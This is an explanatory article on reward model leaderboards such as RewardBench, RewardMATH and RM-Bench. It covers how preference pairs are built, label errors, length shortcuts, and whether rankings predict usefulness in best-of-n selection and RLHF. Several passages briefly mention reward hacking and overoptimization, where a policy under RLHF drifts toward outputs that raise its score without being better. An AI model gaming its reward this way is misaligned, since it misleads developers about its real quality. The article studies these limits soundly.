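# Reward model benchmarks and leaderboards, and why their rankings mislead

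## What a reward model leaderboard measures and what readers infer from it

A reward model, usually built from a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use it in place of a judge, most often a person, whom they cannot consult often enough. A reward model benchmark supplies prompts, each with two or more prepared responses, one of which the benchmark's makers have labelled as better. The leaderboard ranks reward models by how often they give that response the highest score. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, launched the best-known leaderboard, RewardBench, in March 2024.

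Many developers read the top of a reward model leaderboard as advice on which model to use. Understanding the assumptions behind that reading requires knowing how reward models get their scores and what the scores are for.

### How a reward model learns to score

People can say fairly easily which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained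 the language model to write answers that the reward model would score higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference in quality:

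$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training data consists of prompts, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimizing the loss

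$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect on parameter updates.

These formulas use only the differences between scores on the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change any predicted preference, even if the amount varies between prompts. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not mean that the first answer is better.

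### Two uses for the scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy, which is the language model being sampled or trained, writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Selection does not change the policy's parameters. In their experiments for *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. A developer can also train a model on the selected responses, which is called rejection sampling.

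RLHF goes further, because it changes what the policy writes. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output has drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is only reliable on text of roughly the kind it learned from. Developers often maximize the objective with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, the drift penalty comes off the score, and PPO adjusts the policy so that answers with high net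 scores become more likely. Then the next round begins with a slightly different policy, which writes slightly different answers. No person looks at them along the way: the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this stage carried no human labels at all.

### Where else a score can come from

A model trained with the loss above is a scalar reward model. Developers typically build one by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then training it on preference pairs. The leaderboards also include two other kinds of entry.

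A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. The evaluator prompts it to name the best of several responses or to rate each one, then takes a preference from that text.

The remaining sort comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their starting point is the RLHF objective. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes that objective is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

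$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that is infeasible to compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly. Every DPO-trained chat model is therefore also a reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable training has made it, and anyone with both the trained model and its reference model can calculate that score. This mattered for the early leaderboard because DPO models were plentiful and dedicated reward models were scarce. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), listed five leaders, three of which were DPO models.

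### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy puts all these entries on one scale. It is the share of benchmark items on which the chosen response scores above every rejected one. For $N$ items, where item $i$ has a chosen response $y_i^{+}$ and a set $R_i$ of rejected responses,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > \max_{y \in R_i} r(x_i, y) \Big]$$

The original RewardBench has one rejected response per prompt, so random scores yield 50% accuracy. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have three, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. Each benchmark's leaderboard score is an average over subject areas such as safety and mathematics.

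The invented scores below show how the measure behaves. Two reward models, A and B, score one chosen and three rejected responses for each of three prompts.

| Prompt | A: chosen | A: rejected | B: chosen | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 2.1 | 2.0, 2.3, 1.5 | 5.0 | −3.0, −1.0, 0.5 |
| Write a function that reverses a string. | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 | 4.0 | −2.0, 1.0, 3.0 |
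| How do I get wine out of a shirt? | 1.2 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1, −2.0, −4.0 |

If the benchmark includes only the first rejected response in each cell, Model A scores the chosen response higher all three times and gets 100%. Model B gets the wine stain prompt wrong and ends up with 67%. When all three rejected responses are included, Model A fails the Australia prompt, because it gives a wrong answer 2.3 and the right one 2.1. Both models then get 67%, although each still scores the chosen response higher in eight of the nine individual comparisons, because the stricter format gives no credit for beating only two of the three rejected responses.

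Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. In the one-distractor version, A wins every pair by 0.1, which under Bradley-Terry means a 52% chance that a person would agree. B wins two pairs by 8 and 6 and loses the third by 0.1. The average Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs is 0.64 for A and 0.25 for B, so B does much better on the loss that reward models are trained to minimize, but the leaderboard would put A first. Multiplying all of A's scores by a hundred would change neither its accuracy nor which answer wins in best-of-n. The size of the gaps does matter in RLHF, where the objective weighs the scores against the drift penalty. RewardBench 2 partly accounts for gap size in one of its six domains, where prompts have several correct answers and part of the benchmark score depends on gaps.

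Benchmarks ignore the size of the gap between two responses because the labels record only which one someone preferred, not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. One kind of action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The first kind will win 60% of comparisons, and a benchmark made of pairs can't show that the second is worth more on average, even by the evaluator's own scoring.

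### Why researchers wanted a leaderboard

Before 2024, there were few good ways to evaluate a reward model. Developers usually trained a policy against it and judged what the policy wrote. Casper and colleagues describe this test as expensive and noisy, and they point out that the result depends on choices that have little to do with the reward model, such as the learning algorithm and the amount of computing power. A poor result could therefore come from either the reward model or the training run.

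The easier alternative was to hold back some preference pairs and measure accuracy on those. But the newer public preference datasets came without test sets, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) observed in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench. Developers fell back on the test sets of older projects, where accuracy reached at most 60 to 70% because annotators had disagreed so often. Developers who held back a private split got a number that nobody else could compare with theirs. In *Evaluations*, the launch post in the Interconnects newsletter, project lead Nathan Lambert described reward models as central to good RLHF and yet "almost nonexistent in the open".

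RewardBench offered a fixed public set of 2,985 pairs, code that could run many types of reward model, and a leaderboard open to submissions from anyone. Scoring a few thousand prepared responses takes very little compute compared with a training run. The leaderboard covered more than 30 models at launch, and the paper covered more than 80. When Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues surveyed the field in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), RewardBench had over 150 entries and was the most popular benchmark of its kind.

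### From first place to most useful

A leaderboard score measures only how accurately a reward model ranks a fixed set of pairs, but readers have inferred more from it. Ai2, which made the leaderboard, encouraged this when its announcement suggested that researchers use the results to inform how they train language models. Ahrabian and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which of 40 language models makes the best foundation for a reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork led RewardBench on its release and was also the most downloaded of the dedicated reward models the study examined. This is weak evidence that rank drives adoption, since a model of that size also takes little compute to run, which may also explain its downloads. Developers of new training methods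 still report RewardBench scores too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses them to compare its own reward model with scalar models and generative judges in a single table.

The makers were more careful about the last step. Lambert and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that someone still had to establish how scores relate to usefulness in RLHF. Malik and colleagues, a year later, stated the ambition outright: a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will do in use, and so save people the cost of finding out. Whether a given benchmark does so is an empirical matter. The step from "ranks first" to "will be the most useful" can nevertheless be laid out as an argument, with six premises:

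1. The labels track quality. The chosen response is better than the rejected ones, and a reward model cannot pick it out reliably by some other feature, such as its length.
2. Score gaps reflect real differences. When one entry leads another by a point, the lead comes from better judgement and would survive a fresh draw of similar test items.
3. No entry earned its score by exposure to the test. Its developers did not train on the benchmark's prompts or responses, and did not choose their data and settings by watching the benchmark score.
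4. The benchmark measures all entries alike, whether they output a number, write a verdict or supply log-ratios.
5. The test responses resemble those the reward model will have to score once it is in use.
6. Accuracy on those responses is what optimization needs, so that the reward model with the fewest wrong orderings also makes the best guide for selecting answers or training a policy.

From these it is supposed to follow that the reward model in first place will be the most useful one available.

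The first four premises support the claim that the leading entry is the best at telling good responses from bad ones of the kind in the test. Even if that claim is true, the conclusion could still be doubted. In RLHF the policy changes in whatever way raises its score, so a reward model that did very well on prepared text may soon have to score text unlike any of it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also disputes the last premise, arguing that ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful, although some don't harm training and a few help it.

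None of the premises has to hold perfectly for a leaderboard to be useful. If bad labels lowered every model's score by the same amount, the order would not change. Several premises could also fail and the leaderboard might still tend to place better reward models nearer the top, which would make it a useful filter even if first place meant little. So a flaw in the benchmark does not by itself prove that its rankings mislead. The following sections test each premise, then test the conclusion directly by comparing leaderboard ranks with the results researchers got when they used the same reward models.

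## How the chosen and rejected responses are made

Trusting a leaderboard means assuming, first, that the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues lacked human preference data for most RewardBench subsets, so they built the pairs by semi-automatic methods and then checked them by hand. How reliable a label is depends on which method produced it.

### What is in RewardBench

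RewardBench's 2,985 pairs fall into four categories and 23 subsets. (An appendix to the paper gives the total as 2,958, but the subset sizes add up to 2,985.)

| Category | Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
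| | MT-Bench Easy | 28 | rated 10 | rated 1 |
| | MT-Bench Medium | 40 | rated 9 | rated 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard (456) | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | rated 7 or 8 | rated 5 or 6 |
| | LLMBar Natural | 100 | better answer | worse answer |
| | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | answer to the prompt | answer to a related prompt in the dataset |
| | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | answer to the prompt | answer to a similar prompt by GPT-4 |
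| | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | answer to the prompt | deliberately unhelpful answer by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar Manual | 46 | answer to the prompt | hand-made trick answer |
| Safety (740) | Refusals (Dangerous, Offensive) | 200 | refusal | harmful text |
| | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | refusal | compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | compliance | refusal |
| | Do Not Answer | 136 | harmless answer | harmful answer |
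| Reasoning (1,431) | PRM Math | 447 | reference solution | wrong solution by a model |
| | HumanEvalPack (six languages) | 984 | working code | code with a bug |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are tests of chat models, and both use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's. For each AlpacaEval subset, the researchers took all the chosen responses from a model with a high win rate and all the rejected ones from a model with a lower win rate. In the Easy subset, the win rates were 97.7% and 26.5%. For the Length subset, they picked models with different win rates (92.7% and 52.6%) but similar average answer lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so that length would be of little help in identifying the chosen response. MT-Bench comes with GPT-4's ratings of many models' answers on a ten-point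 scale, and the researchers used these ratings to pair answers to the same question. The lowest-rated answers were often gibberish or repetitive text.

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a set of trick questions for language models acting as judges. The rejected response is often well written but answers a slightly different request, which misleads many reward models. Starling-RM-34B, fifth among the open models in the paper, scored 91% on LLMBar's natural pairs but 31% on the Neighbor pairs, well below chance.

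In most of the Safety pairs, the chosen response declines a harmful request. The XSTest Should Respond prompts only sound alarming (one asks how to describe an assassination in a book), so for those the refusal is the rejected response. Including both kinds of prompt exposes reward models that tend to favor refusing, or answering, whether or not the request is harmful. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal on 93% of the dangerous prompts but the helpful answer on only 42% of XSTest's harmless ones. For UltraRM-13b, the figures were 18% and 95%.

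In Reasoning, the code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has a working and a buggy solution to each of 164 problems in six programming languages. The two solutions often differ by only one or two tokens (words or symbols). The math pairs use PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition problems. Each pair contains a reference solution and a wrong one generated by a fine-tuned GPT-4.

Several people checked the pairs against written guidelines, except for pairs that their source, such as LLMBar, had already filtered. Under the guidelines, they could not skip a pair because the choice was hard, since that would make the test artificially easy, but they could remove a pair if both answers were wrong. They removed about a tenth of the MT-Bench completions. In one pair they removed from AlpacaEval, both GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B had made up facts about an add-on for an old file-sharing program.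 Many pairs in MT-Bench Hard differed mainly in style, such as length, and the checkers accepted the existing labels for these as long as some reason supported them.

### From pairs to one score

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts the same. Within Reasoning, the 447 math pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original paper also has a fifth component, Prior Sets, which averages accuracy over four older preference test sets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight because those sets are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. The overall score is

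$$\frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

The paper's top model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on these components, for an overall score of 89.0. Without Prior Sets, its overall score would have been 90.8. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) average only the four main categories and list the same model at 90.4, with a slightly lower Safety score than in the original paper. So two published RewardBench scores may not be comparable, even for the same model.

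The weights also make some pairs matter far more than others. Chat has a quarter as many pairs as Reasoning but counts equally toward the overall score, so one chat pair moves the score about five and a half times as much as one code pair. The 28 MT-Bench Easy pairs, which each compare an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, together count nearly as much as all 164 Python pairs.

### Pairs with a response that is worse by design

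In many of RewardBench's subsets, the rejected response is expected to be worse because of its source. The easiest way to make such pairs, which works for any prompt, is to take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. But this guarantees only that the chosen responses are better on average. In AlpacaEval Hard, the chosen responses come from Tülu 2 DPO 70B and the rejected ones from Davinci003, which is also AlpacaEval's reference model. Tülu 2 DPO 70B has a 95% win rate against Davinci003, so the judge preferred the weaker model's response on about one prompt in twenty. Unless a person catches those pairs, they enter the benchmark with the labels reversed. The method also never tests whether a reward model can choose between two responses from the same model, which best-of-n selection requires.

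Putting an error into a good answer gives more reliable labels. A program that fails is worse than one that works, regardless of taste, and the two versions are otherwise nearly identical. The label is wrong only if the edit is harmless, for instance because it changes a line that never runs. A more serious worry is that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and use code pairs in which the same language model wrote both programs, including the bugs. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning category but 54% on those pairs. Planted bugs can't explain the whole gap, because Frick and colleagues also discarded the easiest problems.

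Some flaws, such as vagueness, are hard to add by hand. A benchmark maker can instead ask a model for a flawed answer, either in the request or in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. GPT-4 wrote the rejected responses in LLMBar's 47 GPTOut pairs after being asked to be unhelpful. One way the RewardBench team got both refusals and compliant answers for XSTest was to run Mistral 7B with and without a system prompt that urged caution. The label is correct only if the model followed its instructions. A capable model may write something useful anyway, or exaggerate the flaw so much that it is easy to spot.

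Rewording the prompt avoids this problem because the model can still answer as well as possible. Someone alters the request slightly, a model answers the altered version, and the benchmark presents that well-written but off-topic answer as a response to the original. If the change was too small, though, the answer may also satisfy the original request, in which case the label means little. These pairs also test a narrow skill. A reward model could be excellent at detecting whether a response answers the request and poor at telling true statements from false ones.

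### Labels assigned after the responses exist

The alternative is to let models answer normally and decide afterwards which response is better. The responses then contain natural mistakes, but the decision can be wrong.

Answer keys and verifier functions leave the least room for dispute. A verifier function is a program that checks a response, for example by running code against tests. Frick and colleagues used such checks for half of their dataset, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took questions from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question. The researchers marked every answer and, with some exceptions, dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. That left 2,555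 prompts with 81,760 responses. For each prompt they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

The lower cut-off is needed because a model can reach the right option on a multiple-choice question by nonsensical reasoning and still be marked correct. It removes only some of these cases, since a model that guesses blindly among GPQA's four options will be right about 25% of the time, which is well inside the permitted range.

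The other half of PPE consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 popular models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs. The votes came from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. A vote is good evidence of what one person preferred at that moment but weaker evidence of quality, because nobody checks whether the voter read both answers or could judge them. Collecting many votes reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not the effect of tastes that most voters share.

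Judge models cost less than people and can label any prompt. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label answers from 14 language models to 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 harmful requests, mostly from logs of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 first listed up to five features that a good answer to each request should have, then rated each answer from 1 to 5, in half points, by how many of those features it had. Two answers to the same prompt could form a pair if their ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, which excluded the easiest comparisons. The paper's tables list 17,131 pairs, although the text gives the total as over 18,000.

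The smallest qualifying gap is half a point, so some labels depend on small differences in GPT-4's ratings. Any bias in those ratings also enters the labels, which favours reward models with the same bias. GPT-4o, which is closely related to GPT-4, came first overall. That alone doesn't prove the labels favoured it, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on the helpfulness pairs.

Majority voting can remove some of a judge's chance errors. A model answers the same question or compares the same pair many times, and the most common result becomes the label. For a math problem without an answer key, the most common final answer can serve as the key. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, because the wrong result then wins almost unanimously. Zhou and colleagues used voting to weight pairs that already had labels. Two language models with about 70 billion parameters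 each voted ten times on every pair, and pairs with clearer majorities counted for more. The weighted scores predicted best-of-n results no better than the unweighted ones. The researchers suspect that the weighting favoured pairs that are easy for large models.

Requiring several judge models to agree removes the quirks of individual judges, but not the ones they share. Chen and colleagues filtered training data in a related way, using a large judge model to evaluate about 109,000 preference pairs and keeping those on which its verdict matched the existing label. This kind of filter removes mislabeled pairs, but also correctly labeled pairs that the judge got wrong. In a benchmark, it would remove the pairs on which a reward model could outperform the judge.

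### One pair from prompt to label

Lambert and colleagues include a pair from the MT-Bench Medium subset that shows how these steps can combine. The user supplies a paragraph about the Amazon and asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in it, with each count on its own line and the lines sorted by count. One model gave the counts as 2, 2 and 1, and another gave 1, 2 and 1. GPT-4 rated the first response 9 out of 10 and the second between 2 and 5. That gap qualified the pair for the Medium subset, with the first response as chosen, and the people who checked the pair kept it.

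The paragraph contains "Amazon" seven times and "river" six times, counting capitals and the possessive "river's". So both responses are wrong, and GPT-4 gave one of them a near-perfect rating. The chosen response is still slightly better, because its count for "Amazon" is closer and its lines are in order. But a reward model that could count the words would have little reason to prefer either response, and the benchmark would still mark it wrong for picking the rejected one.

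An error can enter at every stage here. The prompt is unclear about whether "river's" and "you'll" count, so even a careful judge has no definite answer to compare with. The judge then misrated a response. The pairing rule ranked the two responses by their ratings, whether or not the ratings were right. The human check was the last safeguard, but someone comparing two short lists of numbers may not recount the paragraph. The checkers did catch other mistakes. For example, they removed a role-play pair from MT-Bench Hard because the ranking was clearly wrong.

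### What wrong labels do to a ranking

Zhou and colleagues tested labels directly by asking three people to compare 200 randomly chosen pairs, with no ties allowed. The annotators agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. For RewardBench the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. On helpfulness, RewardBench's labels matched human opinion about as well as GPT-4's ratings did. People often disagree about which of two decent answers is better, and Zhou and colleagues put the usual ceiling for agreement on such labels at 70 to 80%, so these results don't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

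How much damage wrong labels do depends on whether they are random. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have the wrong label, and that these errors have nothing to do with what any reward model tends to prefer. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 95%, one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. The gaps between the models shrink a little, but their order stays the same apart from sampling noise.

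Systematic errors can change the ranking. Suppose instead that all the wrong labels favour the longer response, and that two reward models are equally good on the other 95% of pairs. On the mislabelled pairs, the first model always prefers the longer response and the second always prefers the better one. The first model will lead by five points because its mistakes match the wrong labels. In the original RewardBench paper, five points was more than the gap between fifth and ninth place among the open models.

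### Correct answers or preferred answers

Calling a label wrong assumes a standard for what makes one response better than another. Benchmark makers have used two standards, objective correctness and human preference.

Lambert and colleagues lean towards the objective standard, arguing that when one answer is better for factual or other clear reasons, a good reward model should choose it every time. This makes 100% a meaningful target, whereas disagreement between people lowers the highest achievable score on preference data. It is also harder for a reward model to score well on correctness by judging style. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports results for a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, judges by length. On hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of human votes, a higher share than five trained reward models achieved. The best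 entry, a group of judge models, reached only 68.6%. On the pairs with answer keys, the baseline averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

The case for using human preference is that most requests, such as those for advice or a story, have no answer key. Even where a key exists, it doesn't distinguish a clear correct answer from a muddled one. What people want also varies with the situation. Zhou and colleagues point out that brevity is good in a summary but not necessarily in creative writing, and that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal while one about self-harm also calls for compassion.

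The choice of standard can change which reward model looks best. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came third of 16 entries on PPE's answer-key pairs but fell below the length baseline on human votes for hard prompts. A developer selecting working code has good reason to care about the first result, while one building a chat assistant has more reason to care about the second. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes better predicted how chat models turned out after training, but they measured the outcome by votes on the same website.

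RewardBench's overall score mixes two standards. Its code pairs test whether a reward model can spot a bug, and its MT-Bench pairs test whether the model agrees with GPT-4's ratings. A one-point lead could come from either, so a developer who needs one of these abilities has to look at the subset scores.

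## Pairs that can be told apart without judging quality

A correctly labelled pair can still be a poor test. If every chosen response in a benchmark is shorter than the rejected one, a reward model that gives shorter text a higher score will rank every pair correctly. A pair is an easy contrast when its responses differ in some feature other than quality and a reward model can score well by tracking that feature. The feature may be length, formatting, the number of steps in a solution, a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", or the habits of the person or model that wrote the text.

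Pairs can also be easy because one response is far better than the other, as in RewardBench's MT-Bench Easy subset. Two good reward models will both get nearly all of these pairs right, so the pairs don't help anyone choose between them. But a model still has to recognize a bad answer, which it doesn't have to do when a surface feature such as style separates the responses. Rewriting both responses in the same style can distinguish the two cases, because accuracy should stay high if the quality gap made the pairs easy and drop towards chance if the models were relying on style.

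### How a shortcut changes a ranking

Suppose a reward model correctly judges a share $k$ of the pairs on their merits and goes by length on the rest. If length points to the chosen response in a share $f$ of those remaining pairs, the model's accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)f$$

The table applies this to two invented sets of math pairs. The chosen solution is shorter in 90% of pairs in the unmatched set and 50% in the matched set.

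| Scorer | Pairs judged on merit | Method for the rest | Unmatched set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0% | picks the shorter | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | 60% | picks the shorter | 96% | 80% |
| Model D | 80% | guesses | 90% | 90% |

Model D judges mathematics better than Model C, but on the unmatched set it scores six points lower and ties with a scorer that cannot assess mathematics. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make this incorrect ranking look more certain.

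Benchmark makers can add pairs in which a feature favours the worse response, instead of matching the two responses on that feature. RewardBench does this with refusals. Across its Refusals and XSTest subsets, a scorer that always favours refusing gets 354 pairs right and 250 wrong, an accuracy of 59%.

### RewardBench's math pairs

RewardBench has no such safeguard in its math subset. People wrote the 447 chosen solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF generated the rejected ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) identified the problem that people often skip steps a model would write out, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and the machine-generated ones 407.1. Comparing average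 lengths, as Ai2 did with the RewardBench data, can reveal a gap like this, but not a difference in who or what wrote a solution or in how it sets out its steps.

RewardBench may also favour reward models trained on GPT-4 data. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) warn in *RM-Bench* that when a strong model writes the better answers and a weak model writes the worse ones, reward models can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response in AlpacaEval Easy, so training on answers that GPT-4 wrote or favoured could help there. But that subset has only 100 pairs, and versions of GPT-4 also wrote the rejected responses in the 447 math pairs and in 47 of the LLMBar pairs. A general preference for GPT-4's writing would therefore get more of these pairs wrong than right. A preference for its chat style might still help, because the GPT-4 version that wrote the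 rejected math responses was trained without RLHF and probably writes differently.

Kim and colleagues (2024) also object to using a single rejected solution per problem, because one comparison is too small a sample of the mistakes a reward model will encounter. Their replacement, RewardMATH, has one correct and nine incorrect solutions for each problem, so guessing yields a ranking accuracy of 10%. The correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of the human one, and the incorrect solutions come from various models. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit: a problem scores 1 if the correct solution comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

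RewardMATH changed part of the ranking from RewardBench's math pairs. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top on those pairs, a surprising result for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on competition problems. On RewardMATH, it scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first on RewardMATH.

*AceMath* (2024), a project on training math models, contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's math pairs with 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Only part of this drop comes from removing the shortcut, because RewardMATH is also stricter and requires the correct solution to beat all nine rejected ones. A model with an independent 87.5% chance of winning each comparison would win all nine only 30% of the time.

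### Separating the two changes

Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models' scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of policies optimized against them, while their scores on RewardBench's math pairs had almost no correlation with those results. RewardMATH changed both the style and the number of solutions, so this result alone can't show which change mattered.

The 2025 study helps to separate them. Kim and colleagues measured how far best-of-n selection with each of 14 reward models strayed from the true reward, here the correctness of the final answer. They then tested the same models on 16 benchmark designs and calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in that measure explained by benchmark scores. The table shows results for six of the designs and two policies.

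| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, by a person | one, by GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| one, by a person | one, from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
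| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | nine, from random models (RewardMATH's design) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| three, from random models | three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

With only 14 reward models, an $r^2$ below about 0.28 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so none of the first three designs has a clear relationship with the outcome. Changing the source of only the chosen or only the rejected solutions did little, but changing both produced most of the improvement, even with just one rejected solution. Variety among the rejected solutions also helped. When they all came from a single model, $r^2$ for the first policy fell from 0.82 to 0.50 (Gemma 2 27B) or 0.68 (Qwen1.5 7B).

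RewardMATH's correct and wrong solutions still differ in more than correctness, because GPT-4 phrased every correct one and other models supplied wrong ones. This seems to do little harm, since the result is about the same when both kinds of solution come from a mix of models (last row).

Some evidence also suggests that RewardMATH measures mathematical understanding. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between scores on the MATH test and on RewardMATH across eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This would be expected if passing takes mathematical skill, although models that are better at math also tend to be better at most other things.

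### RM-Bench: the same error in three styles

RM-Bench covers more than mathematics and deliberately varies length and formatting. Liu and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

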